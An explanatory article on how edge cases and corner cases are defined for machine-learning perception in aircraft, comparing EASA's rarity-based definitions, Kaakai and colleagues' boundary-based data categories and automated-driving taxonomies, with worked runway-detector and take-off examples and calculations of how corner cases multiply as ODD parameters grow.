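# Edge cases and corner cases for machine-learning perception in aircraft: defining them, finding them and obtaining the data

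## Machine-learning perception in aircraft and the conditions it is designed for

Machine-learning perception in aircraft uses trained models, usually neural networks, to find things in camera images that a pilot would otherwise find by eye, such as a runway, a taxiway line or another aircraft. These models tend to perform well in conditions that are common in their training data and less predictably elsewhere. Regulators nevertheless expect evidence about conditions that aircraft seldom meet, such as a low sun over a wet runway. Engineers call rare or extreme conditions edge cases and corner cases. They need a written description of the conditions the model must handle to decide whether such a case counts and whether the data cover it.

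### Three perception tasks

Runway detection supports landing. Pilots on a visual approach judge distance and path from the apparent size and shape of the runway, as Airbus's innovation centre Acubed explains in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*. Some airliners can already land automatically, but only on certain runways. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes a camera-based alternative, the Visual Landing System of the Swiss company Daedalean, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). A neural network locates the runway and its corners in a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Conventional software then uses the corners to compute the aircraft's position and its deviation from the planned glide path. If the corners are wrong, the computed position is wrong and the system guides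 the pilot along a false path. EASA rates the possible consequences as high as Hazardous, the class just below Catastrophic, even though the system only displays advice. They could be worse if the system were connected to the autopilot.

Centre-line tracking keeps a taxiing aircraft on the taxiway. The model takes an image of the pavement ahead and outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the painted line and the angle between the line and the aircraft's heading. A controller steers to reduce both to zero, so a wrong value can send the aircraft onto the grass or into a parked aircraft. Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, another of EASA's use cases, combines centre-line and obstacle detection with software that plans a route from the air traffic controller's radio clearance and drives the aircraft along it. The flight crew can override the system at any time, but they have to notice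 an error early enough to correct it.

Machine-learning models detect other aircraft to help avoid collisions. A model takes an image, or a short sequence of images, of the surrounding sky and draws a box around each aircraft in view, often with an estimate of its direction and distance. A miss is more dangerous than a false detection because it produces no warning, but a false detection can prompt an unnecessary manoeuvre. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is only about 5 pixels wide at a distance of 2 kilometres. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, it would cover that distance in 20 seconds.

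### Why behaviour depends on the data

Engineers usually build all three kinds of model by supervised learning, which means training on examples that come with the right answer. For Daedalean's runway images the right answer, or label, is the position of the four runway corners, which annotators mark in every image. A cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce that difference. Training therefore looks for weights *w* that make the average cost small:

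(1/n) × Σ C(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label, f_w(x_i) the model's output, C the cost function and n the number of images. A condition that appears in 1 per cent of the images supplies 1 per cent of the terms in that sum. If a condition appears in none of the images, the model's behaviour in that condition results only from what it learned from other images.

Developers use a separate validation set to compare versions of a model, and a test set to estimate how the final version performs on new images. A network may do well on a runway only because that runway was in its training data, so the data needs to be split carefully. EASA's landing use case divides the data by runway and by landing, and gives the test set to an independent group whose data the developers cannot access. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset for runway detection,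 reserves about half of its airports for testing.

Neither precaution makes up for a missing condition. Suppose snow covers the runway in 1 per cent of the test images, and a detector misses the runway in all of those but finds it in 99.5 per cent of the others. Its overall score is still 98.5 per cent. The problem is greater in LARD 2.0, which contains around 110,000 synthetic images from five sources, all in optimal weather, because some of the sources cannot render night or bad weather. Even a perfect score on that test set would not show how a detector behaves in rain.

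With conventional software, a programmer can write a requirement for snow and a reviewer can look for the code that meets it. With a trained model, meeting a requirement also depends on the choice of images. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, therefore treats a model's behaviour as inseparable from its data and learning process.

Camera settings also affect the images a network receives. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, report on eighteen approaches over two test flights of Daedalean's system in Florida. They judged that the system performed well. On the second flight, a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond limit on exposure made the images darker than the scene appeared to human eyes, so a description of the light outside would not have been enough to predict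 what the network received.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

Aviation engineers start from the operational domain (OD), the operating conditions for which they design a whole system. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) treat the OD as a specification of all the foreseeable conditions in which the product must work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the corresponding specification for the machine-learning part. It consists of individual measurable conditions, called ODD parameters, such as visibility or distance to the runway. It also specifies their permitted ranges, the dependencies between them and, where they matter, their distributions.

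The term ODD came from the car industry, where the standard SAE J3016 applies it to a complete driving system. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that EASA narrowed the term to the machine-learning part. Usage still varies, and the same paper uses "system-level ODD" for roughly what EASA calls the OD.

Engineers allocate a share of the operating conditions to each system on the aircraft, then divide that share among its subsystems. The AI/ML constituent, as EASA calls it, is at the bottom of this hierarchy. It consists of one or more models and the conventional software or hardware that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. A model's domain may be smaller than the constituent's.

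Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a function used during take-off. The aircraft's flight envelope covers all phases of flight, but the constituent receives only speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. In their example, there is too little take-off data from below sea level for machine learning, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The constituent then needs another way to handle airports below sea level, perhaps by recognising the condition and withholding the model's output. The speed range also contains an easy mistake, because heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, the written ODD is too narrow and they will discover the gap only in service.

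Allocating an aircraft-level requirement to a model also means restating it in terms of the model's inputs. The requirement might call for landings in mist or bright sunshine, but a camera model receives only pixels. Cappi and colleagues therefore translate weather into image properties such as contrast and brightness, and ask for a justification of each translation. Limits found in the model can also change the system's requirements. Cappi and colleagues found that a detector would struggle to pick the right runway out of several, so they restricted the ODD to scenes where the aircraft is in the approach path of only one, and referred that restriction back to the system's designers. Such a restriction can exclude much commercial traffic. The original dataset in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) covered only single-runway airports, whereas airports with two or more runways handle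 80 per cent of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

ODD parameters usually fall into the three groups that Kaakai and colleagues set out. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, including weather and, for optical sensors, brightness and contrast. Operational parameters describe the aircraft's own state, such as altitude, pitch and roll. System health parameters specify whether the function must work only when everything is in order or also when, for example, a sensor has failed.

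### A runway detector with ten parameters

The table below gives example ranges for a camera-based runway detector. For its landing use case, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather as the main parameters of the OD, and adds brightness and contrast for the ODD, but it gives no numerical ranges. The table's ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude come from LARD 2.0. The other five are illustrative values for a daytime system and have no published source.

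| ODD parameter | Permitted range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | Bougacha and colleagues |
| Lateral angle from the centre line | −3° to +3° | Bougacha and colleagues |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 1.8° to 5.2° | Bougacha and colleagues |
| Pitch | −15° to +5° | Bougacha and colleagues |
| Roll | −30° to +30°, narrower close to the runway | Bougacha and colleagues |
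| Sun elevation | 0° to 70° | Illustrative |
| Visibility | 2 to 20 km | Illustrative |
| Precipitation | none, light, moderate, heavy | Illustrative |
| Runway surface state | dry, wet, standing water, snow or ice | Illustrative |
| Contrast with the surroundings | 0.05 to 0.8 | Illustrative |

Contrast here is the difference between the average brightness of the runway and the ground beside it, divided by the sum of the two, so 0 means they are equally bright. The first five parameters are operational and the last five are environmental. The example has no system health parameter, which amounts to assuming a working camera with a clean lens. It also omits yaw, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway, although both LARD 2.0 and Cappi and colleagues include it.

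The geometric ranges cover very different images, although they look narrow. At 6,000 metres from the threshold, the aircraft may be about 200 to 570 metres above the runway and up to about 310 metres to either side of the centre line. With the 1,024-pixel camera from the collision-avoidance example, a 45-metre-wide runway is about 7 pixels wide at that distance and about 140 pixels wide at 280 metres.

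Some of the parameters constrain one another. Bougacha and colleagues permit 30 degrees of roll at distances beyond 4,500 metres, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees closer in. A detector also cannot be expected to find a runway 6 kilometres away when visibility is 2 kilometres, and fresh snow alters both the surface state and the contrast. The ODD is therefore smaller than the ten-dimensional box formed by the separate ranges, and defining it requires specifying these dependencies too.

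The limits are design decisions. Cappi and colleagues, whose team shares several members with LARD 2.0's, allowed only 10 degrees of roll at any distance and a pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. An aircraft banking at 20 degrees, 5 kilometres out, is therefore outside their domain but inside LARD 2.0's.

Ranges also do not specify how often each value occurs. LARD 2.0 samples its values uniformly, so an aircraft near the edge of the approach cone is as likely as one on the centre line. In real traffic, these positions are not equally likely. Weather also varies by place, and Cappi and colleagues note that Toulouse and Montreal would need different weather distributions. Any judgement that a condition is rare must therefore specify whether it is rare in the dataset or in service.

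### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The European documents that these terms come from are not yet law. EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper in March 2024 as guidance for systems that assist a human or share tasks with one. The agency can refer to it when certifying an individual product while formal rules are being prepared. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at development assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding. Level B is normally assigned when a failure would be classed as Hazardous, so a landing system in that class would probably need an independent conventional check alongside the model.

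In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. EASA's paper for the September conference still lists it as proposed.

EASA began formal rulemaking with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. These are general requirements for aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would connect them to the regulations of each aviation domain. For a runway detector, the connection to aircraft certification matters most. EASA's September overview of its recent work still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and lists no second notice.

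The position of the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less clear. It sponsored the study by Balduzzi and colleagues and sent researchers to the flight tests, and one aim of the project was to inform future policy. But the published report carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy, so an applicant cannot take it as showing what the FAA will accept.

Industry has been writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In September, the joint committee told an FAA technical meeting in its presentation on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. Either body can confirm whether it met that date. EUROCAE planned the supporting information for June 2027. Kaakai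 and colleagues wrote their data categories as reference terms for the standard, and they define edge and corner cases differently from EASA, so the choice of document affects definitions as well as procedure.

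## What counts as an edge case or a corner case

EASA calls a condition an edge case when it is rare, while Kaakai and colleagues call it an edge case when it lies at the limit of what the designers permit. The two definitions often cover the same conditions, because designers tend to set limits where conditions become unusual. But a condition can meet only one of them, since a rare value can lie in the middle of a permitted range and an aircraft can reach a limit on every flight. Researchers in automated driving use other definitions, some of which depend on the model or its training data.

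The label affects what evidence a developer needs. EASA divides its robustness objectives into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, and counts edge and corner cases among the adverse conditions. Heavy rain therefore needs its own evidence if it is classed as an edge case, but an average can hide poor results in heavy rain if the developer classes it as nominal, EASA's word for ordinary data inside the ODD.

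### EASA's rarity definition

In the definitions annexed to its 2024 concept paper, EASA describes an edge case as a situation that occurs rarely on one ODD parameter, meaning that the value has a "low representation" in that parameter's distribution. A corner case involves at least two parameters and is rare on all of them. Let p_i be the marginal frequency for parameter i, which is the share of landings in which it takes the value in question, and let t be the share below which a value counts as rare. A landing is then:

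- an edge case if p_i < t for at least one parameter
- a corner case if p_i < t for at least two parameters

On this reading, every corner case is also an edge case on each of the parameters involved.

EASA gives no value for t, and the classification depends heavily on it. Suppose heavy precipitation occurs in 2 per cent of landings, and snow or ice on the runway in 0.5 per cent. A landing in heavy snowfall on a snow-covered runway is a corner case if t is 5 per cent, an edge case if t is 1 per cent, and nominal if t is 0.1 per cent.

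For continuous parameters, whether a value counts as rare also depends on the width of the bins. A visibility of exactly 2.3 kilometres almost never recurs, so a developer has to divide the range into bins and count the landings in each. If landings were spread evenly over visibilities from 2 to 20 kilometres, each of 18 one-kilometre bins would hold 5.6 per cent of them, while each of 180 bins of 100 metres would hold 0.56 per cent. With t at 1 per cent, changing to the narrower bins would make every visibility rare.

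EASA includes the distribution within which the constituent should operate in the ODD, so the frequencies used to identify edge cases should come from expected service, not from the dataset. LARD 2.0 samples aircraft positions uniformly, so counting its images would produce no edge cases on the position parameters.

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) also found no common definition or numerical limit when they surveyed methods for road vehicles in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. They argue that a suitable limit depends on the system's capabilities, its ODD, the regulations and the organisation's safety objectives. Under the definition they adopt, a rare situation counts if it will occur often enough across a fully deployed fleet to be a problem. A condition present in one landing in 100,000 would probably never appear in a test programme of 1,000 landings, but a fleet making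 a million landings a year would meet it about ten times a year.

Unlike EASA's, their definition also requires that the situation need specific design attention. Under EASA's wording, a landing in a clear sky with the sun high is an edge case if few landings take place at that sun elevation, even though the light may be excellent. Choosing test cases by rarity alone can therefore fill a test plan with easy ones. But a developer can calculate rarity before anyone has agreed on which conditions are difficult.

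The term "infeasible corner case" does not fit well with the other terms in the annex. EASA defines it as a case that the designers did not intend the function to handle, so it lies outside the ODD. Such a case is not part of the ODD's distribution, so it cannot be rare within it. The term still works if each parameter is taken separately. A roll of 30 degrees and a distance of 280 metres may each be rare but within the permitted range, while the ODD excludes the combination. The term makes more sense geometrically, because the permitted ranges form a box and the ODD leaves out some of its corners. Kaakai and colleagues had used the term in this way in 2023, with the phrase "not part of the functional intent", which also appears in EASA's definition. EASA may have combined vocabulary from two approaches.

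The concept paper's 2024 wording may not be final. EASA's public summary of NPA 2025-07 defines neither edge case nor corner case, so a developer relying on the concept paper should compare it with the full text of the notice. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues still treated the concept paper as EASA's current guidance in their German Aerospace Center study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

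### The boundary definition and its six data categories

Kaakai and colleagues sort all the data a machine-learning function may encounter into six categories. One of these, the corner case, has two types. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the runway detector with ten parameters. If an example does not mention a parameter, its value is well inside its range.

| Category | Definition | Example for the runway detector |
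|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its boundary, and correct with respect to the requirements | 3 km from the threshold in light rain, with 10 km visibility |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Visibility of 1 km |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a permitted extreme | Visibility of 2 km, with the aircraft 1.5 km from the threshold |
| Corner case, feasible | At least one parameter at a permitted extreme, and inside the ODD at one of its vertices | Approach angle of 5.2° with the sun at 0° |
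| Corner case, infeasible | At least one parameter at an extreme, but outside the functional intent and the ODD | 6 km from the threshold with visibility of 2 km |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of an error in data management | Visibility of 6,000 feet (1.8 km) recorded as 6,000 metres |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its description lacks a parameter | A second runway in view of a detector designed for one |

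The reverse of novelty occurs when data look like outliers but would have been nominal if the ODD had included another parameter. For example, a designer might exclude visibility below 2 kilometres and later find that the detector works at 1.5 kilometres when the runway lights are on. Adding a lighting parameter would bring those landings inside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues expect such discoveries during testing, ODD validation or service, and designers would then revise the ODD.

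EASA's definitions of inlier and novelty are almost the same as these. Its definition of outlier differs slightly because it requires a value outside the range of at least one parameter. A roll of 30 degrees at 280 metres from the runway is within both separate ranges, so it might not be an outlier under EASA's definition. Kaakai and colleagues count it as one because they class every infeasible corner case as an outlier. The two definitions agree on this case if "range" means the narrower range that applies at that distance, which EASA's definition of the ODD allows.

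### How the category depends on the level: a take-off envelope

The take-off function introduced earlier shows why a category has to refer to a particular level of the system. The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, while the model's altitude range starts at 0 feet. Kaakai and colleagues classify the first four points below differently for the constituent and the model, and the last as infeasible for both.

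| Speed and altitude | For the model | For the constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The first point, at an altitude of 0 feet, lies on the model's boundary because the model may not receive any lower altitude. The same point lies inside the constituent's range, which extends to 1,300 feet below sea level. Two teams could therefore test a take-off from the same coastal airport and disagree about whether it is an edge case, without either being wrong. A test report that uses the term "edge case" needs to specify whether it refers to the model's ODD or the constituent's.

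Revising a limit can also change a point's category. The point at Mach 0.4 and 5,000 feet is an edge case for the constituent. If the designers raise the speed limit to Mach 0.5 to include heavy cargo aircraft, that point becomes nominal, even though the aircraft, the data and the model are unchanged. Points between Mach 0.4 and 0.5, previously outliers for the constituent, are now inside its ODD.

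The point at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is infeasible because no runway exists at that altitude. Stefani and colleagues separate combinations that physics rules out from those that are unlikely according to the data. They would drop combinations with negligible probability from the test requirements only if the certification authority accepts it. The runway example belongs to neither group, since it depends on where airports have been built, and someone could build a higher one. A developer who calls a corner case infeasible should therefore record whether the reason is physical, operational or statistical.

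Kaakai and colleagues also use the envelope to illustrate the two categories of deceptive data. In their example of an inlier, a scaling error turns a reading at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet into one at 2,000 feet, and the model responds with a value suited to the wrong altitude. Their example of a novelty is at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, where the model responds as if the speed were Mach 0.225. They attribute this to air temperature, which the two-parameter ODD leaves out. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number. These Mach numbers can only be schematic, because at that altitude, air 30 degrees Celsius warmer than standard would reduce Mach 0.3 only to about Mach 0.28.

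### Problems in the boundary wording

The printed definitions conflict with how Kaakai and colleagues use the terms. Let k be the number of ODD parameters at a permitted extreme. An edge case has k = 1 and a corner case has k ≥ 1, so every edge case is also a corner case. But they call their categories disjoint for any one allocation, and classify the point at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet only as an edge case for the model. In their flight-envelope example, they also describe infeasible corner cases as having two or more parameters at extreme values, so they almost certainly meant "at least two" in the definition of a corner case. With that correction, a point on the boundary is an edge case if k = 1 and a corner case if k ≥ 2.

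Read literally, the reference to vertices also means that a corner case in a box-shaped ODD needs every parameter to be at an extreme, which for the runway detector means all ten at once. Two extremes are enough to reach a vertex when there are two parameters, but with three they only place the point on a line between vertices. "Two or more extremes" is a more useful rule, and it also suits the example with a steep approach and a low sun. Kaakai and colleagues note that an ODD without vertices, such as an oval region, has no feasible corner cases. That follows from the reference to vertices, but it would be strange in a safety assessment, because rounding off the corners of a domain does not make conditions near its boundary easier.

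A definition of an edge case must also specify which limit to use when the permitted range of one parameter depends on another. LARD 2.0 permits 30 degrees of roll far from the runway but only 15 degrees at 3,000 metres. An aircraft with 15 degrees of roll at 3,000 metres is therefore at the limit for that distance, but at only half the overall maximum. The limit for the given distance seems the better choice for finding edge cases, because exceeding it takes the aircraft out of the ODD.

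Measured values also rarely fall exactly on a limit. A developer collecting images with the sun at 0 degrees has to accept a margin, such as anything below 1 degree. The boundary definition therefore needs a number too, for the size of the margin, though it doesn't need a frequency.

Some extreme parameter values are ordinary. Every take-off begins at Mach 0, so under the corrected definition every take-off at sea level begins with a corner case for the model. Similarly, if "none" and "dry" count as the minimum values of the runway detector's precipitation and surface-state parameters, an approach in dry weather is a corner case. Designers can avoid this by stating which end of a scale makes the task harder, but the definition does not include that judgement.

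Despite these faults, the boundary definition is useful early in a project because designers can apply it as soon as they have fixed the ranges, before they have data on how often each condition occurs. Collecting more images does not change which cases count as edge cases. Limits are also worth examining separately because a model may have training examples on only one side of a limit, whereas it can have them on both sides of a value inside the range.

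### Definitions from automated driving

Rahmani and colleagues report a distinction by Vater and co-authors that differs from both aviation definitions. In it, an edge case has one parameter at its boundary, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case is a rare combination of values that are each normal, such as moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic when another vehicle suddenly brakes. Under this definition, a developer has to look at how often the values occur together, because none of them is unusual on its own.

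In the same survey's definition, an edge case can be novel rather than rare, meaning new on the roads, as electric scooters once were. This is unrelated to novelty in EASA's sense, which arises because the ODD lacks a parameter. Rahmani and colleagues include studies of both edge and corner cases because researchers often use the terms interchangeably. They distinguish both from anomalies, which are data that deviate strongly from what is expected. A strange object far from the road may be an anomaly without making the car's task harder.

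#### Layered taxonomies

Another tradition sorts cases by where the difficulty appears. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, summarise five levels:

- Pixel level: values outside the expected range in a few pixels or across much of the image, as when the sun overexposes the camera.
- Domain level: a large, constant change in appearance while the objects keep their meaning, such as an airfield under snow.
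- Object level: something of an unknown kind, such as an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway.
- Scene level: known objects in an unusual number or place, such as an aircraft parked on a taxiway.
- Scenario level: an unusual or risky pattern over time, such as a vehicle that starts to cross the runway during the approach.

A later version covers other sensors as well as cameras. According to Rahmani and colleagues, it sorts cases into sensor, content, temporal and method layers. The sensor layer includes faulty hardware, and the method layer contains cases that arise from the model itself, such as inputs it is highly uncertain about.

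These taxonomies work well as checklists. Pilots and engineers can go through the levels and name cases that no ODD parameter describes, which a frequency table or a list of limits would not prompt them to do. But a case's level does not show whether it is rare, inside the ODD or in the dataset. Schmidt and colleagues point out that one taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some production cars from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams. Similarly, a row of aircraft waiting to take off could look like an unusual number of objects at the scene level, but a taxiing system at a busy airport would meet one every day.

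#### Definitions relative to the data or the model

Schmidt and colleagues propose to define corner cases by the training data instead. Let x be a new image as the sensor records it, y its correct label, and P the distribution of images and labels in the training data. The new image is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

This definition covers two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar, but part of it shows something whose label is absent or nearly absent from the training data. In a co-variate corner case, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. Most of the layered taxonomy fits this definition. Pixel-level and domain-level cases count as co-variate, and object-level cases count as semantic. Scene-level cases are less clear, because a known object in an odd place matters only if the model's output depends on location.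 Some scenario-level cases do not fit at all. For example, a child hidden behind a parked car is a danger even if the training data contain many such streets, because the image does not show the child.

Taken literally, the formula makes almost every new photograph a corner case, because any image outside a finite collection has zero probability under it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate density. One of their methods treats rarity as distance from the data. It measures how close the network's internal representation of a new image is to its representations of known images, and compares the result with a threshold that, again, someone has to choose.

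As Schmidt and colleagues point out, a case also stops counting as a corner case once the developer adds it to the training data. A definition that depends on the training data helps a team decide which images to collect next. It is less suitable for certification, because a developer could shorten the list of corner cases by adding a few images of each, whether or not the model then handled them correctly. An authority would want a list that doesn't change when the model is retrained. EASA uses a separate term, out-of-distribution data, for data that differ from the training data, and defines edge and corner cases relative to the ODD. Snow may thus be a nominal condition in an ODD for northern airports and still be out-of-distribution for a model trained on summer images.

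It is also possible to define corner cases by the model's expected error. Let C be the cost function from training, f(x) the model's output, and r a weight for how much an error matters in the situation. A relevant image is a corner case if

E[r × C(f(x), y)] > τ

where E is the expected value, taken over the possible labels y, and τ is a threshold. A runway detector could receive a higher weight close to the ground, where little time remains to correct a false position. This brings in the consequences of an error, which the rarity and boundary definitions leave out. Schmidt and colleagues object that the weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on a specific model. For test evidence there is the further drawback that a condition leaves the list as soon as the model performs well in it, although an authority would still want to see the successful result.

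### Five examples under each definition

The following table compares the definitions on five cases for the runway detector. The boundary column uses the corrected rule that a corner case has at least two extreme values. The first row assumes an ODD extended to night, because the illustrative ODD covers only daytime and would make any night approach an outlier. The sun in the third row is low but above the ODD's limit of 0 degrees.

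| Case | Rarity | Boundary | Combination | Layered taxonomy | Training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night approach; half of all landings are at night | Nominal | Nominal for most sun elevations; edge case if the parameter is only "day or night" | Neither | Domain level | Co-variate if all training images are from daytime |
| Steepest permitted approach, routine at one airport | Edge case across the fleet; nominal at that airport | Edge case | Edge case | No clear level | Co-variate if steep approaches are missing |
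| Low sun on a wet runway; each common, seldom together | Nominal | Nominal | Corner case | Pixel level if glare saturates the image | Co-variate if the combination is missing |
| Closed runway marked with an X; no parameter describes it | Novelty | Novelty | Edge case, as a rare situation that needs design attention | Object level | Semantic if closed runways are missing |
| Dirty lens | Novelty | Novelty | Edge case, for the same reason | Pixel level; sensor layer in the later version | Co-variate if the lens was always clean |

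Whether a night approach counts as an edge case can depend on the parameter chosen. If the parameter has only two values, day and night, both are extremes, so the boundary definition makes every landing at least an edge case. A continuous measure such as sun elevation avoids this. If corner cases are instead defined by the training distribution, and developers collected all their images by day, half of the landings in service would be corner cases for the model.

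Under the rarity definition, the steep approach is an edge case for the fleet as a whole but not for an airline based at that airport, which flies it every day. A manufacturer designing for the whole fleet would probably classify it by how often the fleet flies it, and so label it an edge case. A weakness that seems tolerable on the fleet average would then affect most of that airline's landings.

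The closed runway counts as a "novelty" only if the designers would have excluded closed runways had they thought of them. If they wanted the detector to recognise the X and reject the runway, the image belongs inside the ODD. No listed parameter is then rare or extreme, so both EASA and Kaakai and colleagues would class the image as nominal. Yet a detector that reports a closed runway as usable could lead a crew to land on it. A layered checklist is more likely to catch this case, but only if someone using it thinks of runway markings.

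The dirty lens is a novelty only because none of the ten parameters describes the camera's condition. The designers could add a parameter for the share of the lens covered by dirt and permit up to 5 per cent. A lens with 5 per cent covered would then be an edge case under the boundary definition, and also under the rarity definition if such lenses are uncommon. A lens with 20 per cent covered would be an outlier. The new parameter would close a gap in the ODD and set a limit that engineers can test and a maintenance crew can check.

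The row for low sun on a wet runway is the most troubling for aviation, because the combination is nominal under both aviation definitions. Rain clouds usually block the sun, so the two conditions seldom coincide, but when they do, the reflection can hide the runway's edges and markings. EASA's definition of a corner case requires each value to be rare by itself, and the boundary definition requires each to be extreme. A developer can cover such cases by adding a rule that a combination also counts as a corner case when its joint frequency is low, although the number of such combinations grows quickly as the ODD gains parameters.

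## Why the definitions become unclear with many parameters

Both aviation definitions are easy to apply to the take-off envelope, which has only two parameters. The runway detector has ten, and a fuller description that included camera settings, runway markings and terrain could reach fifty. With that many parameters, few landings are ordinary in every respect, so most count as corner cases under the rarity definition. The boundary definition produces more corners than anyone could test.

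### How often a corner case occurs

Let p be the share of landings in which a given parameter takes any of its rare values, whereas the threshold t applies to each value separately. If a parameter has five rare values and each occurs in 1 per cent of landings, p is 5 per cent. Suppose that all d parameters have the same p and are independent, so a rare value of one does not change the probability of a rare value of another.

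The probability that no parameter is rare is (1 − p)^d. For exactly one to be rare, a particular parameter must be rare and the other d − 1 must not be, which has probability p × (1 − p)^(d−1). Any of the d parameters could be the rare one, so the total is d times that. Every other landing is a corner case:

P(at least two rare) = 1 − (1 − p)^d − d × p × (1 − p)^(d−1)

With p at 5 per cent, the formula gives these shares of landings:

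| Number of parameters | No rare value (nominal) | Exactly one rare value | At least two (corner case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 72.1% |

A specific pair of conditions chosen in advance, such as a steep approach and heavy rain, still occurs in only 1 landing in 400. But ten parameters form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225, and any of these pairs can make a landing a corner case. With fifty parameters, a landing has 2.5 rare values on average. EASA counts both edge and corner cases as adverse conditions, so 92 per cent of landings would be adverse and only 7.7 per cent nominal.

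A developer could compensate by tightening the threshold, but with fifty parameters p would have to fall to about 0.15 per cent to bring corner cases back to 0.25 per cent. A test programme of 1,000 landings would then contain only one or two rare values of any given parameter. Snow or ice on the runway, if it occurred in 0.5 per cent of landings, would be too common to count as rare, though few engineers would want to treat it as nominal.

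### What dependence changes

Rare values often have a common cause. In a single landing, a snowstorm lowers visibility, brings heavy precipitation, covers the runway and changes its contrast with the grass. The next table keeps p at 5 per cent for every parameter and varies only how the rare values coincide.

| How rare values coincide | Corner cases, 10 parameters | Corner cases, 50 parameters |
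|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8.6% | 72.1% |
| The same 5% of landings are rare on every parameter | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly in the 10% of landings with poor weather | 10.2% | 33.8% |
| Lowest possible share | 0% | 3.1% |
| Highest possible share | 25% | 100% |

If the same 5 per cent of landings are rare on all fifty parameters, the share of corner cases falls from 72 to 5 per cent and the other 95 per cent of landings are nominal. The poor-weather row is less extreme. It assumes that each parameter has a 32 per cent chance of being rare in poor weather and a 2 per cent chance otherwise, which still averages 5 per cent. Compared with independence, this raises the share of corner cases for ten parameters and lowers it for fifty. Ten independent parameters seldom produce two rare values in the same landing, so concentrating rare values in poor weather creates more corner cases. With fifty, most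 landings would have at least two rare values by chance, and concentrating them in poor weather leaves many other landings with one or none.

The last two rows show the mathematical limits. With fifty parameters, the share of corner cases is lowest if 3.1 per cent of landings have rare values for all parameters and every other landing has exactly one rare value. It is highest if half of all landings have two rare values and half have three. Each parameter is rare equally often in both cases, so a developer who knows only those frequencies cannot tell whether corner cases make up 3 per cent of landings or all of them. The developer would also need to know how often rare values occur together, from records or from a statistical model of how the parameters depend on each other.

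Dependence between parameters can also make a combination of common values rare, as with a low sun and a wet runway. Suppose the sun is below 10 degrees in 20 per cent of landings and the runway is wet in 25 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 5 per cent of landings. The true figure might be 0.1 per cent, yet the combination would still be nominal under EASA's wording.

A rule based on joint frequency would catch this case, but it has to limit how many parameters it considers together. If each of the ten parameters had two equally common values, there would be 1,024 combinations of all ten, each in about 0.1 per cent of landings. Every landing would then have a combination as rare as the low sun on the wet runway. Applying the rule only to pairs avoids this, because each pair of values would occur in 25 per cent of landings. However, it would miss difficulties that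 arise only when three conditions occur together.

### Corners in more than two dimensions

The boundary definition has a similar problem. At each vertex of a box-shaped ODD, every parameter is at its minimum or maximum, so d parameters produce 2^d vertices. Two parameters give 4 vertices, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Rendering one image per vertex at one image per second would take 12 days with twenty parameters and about 36 million years with fifty.

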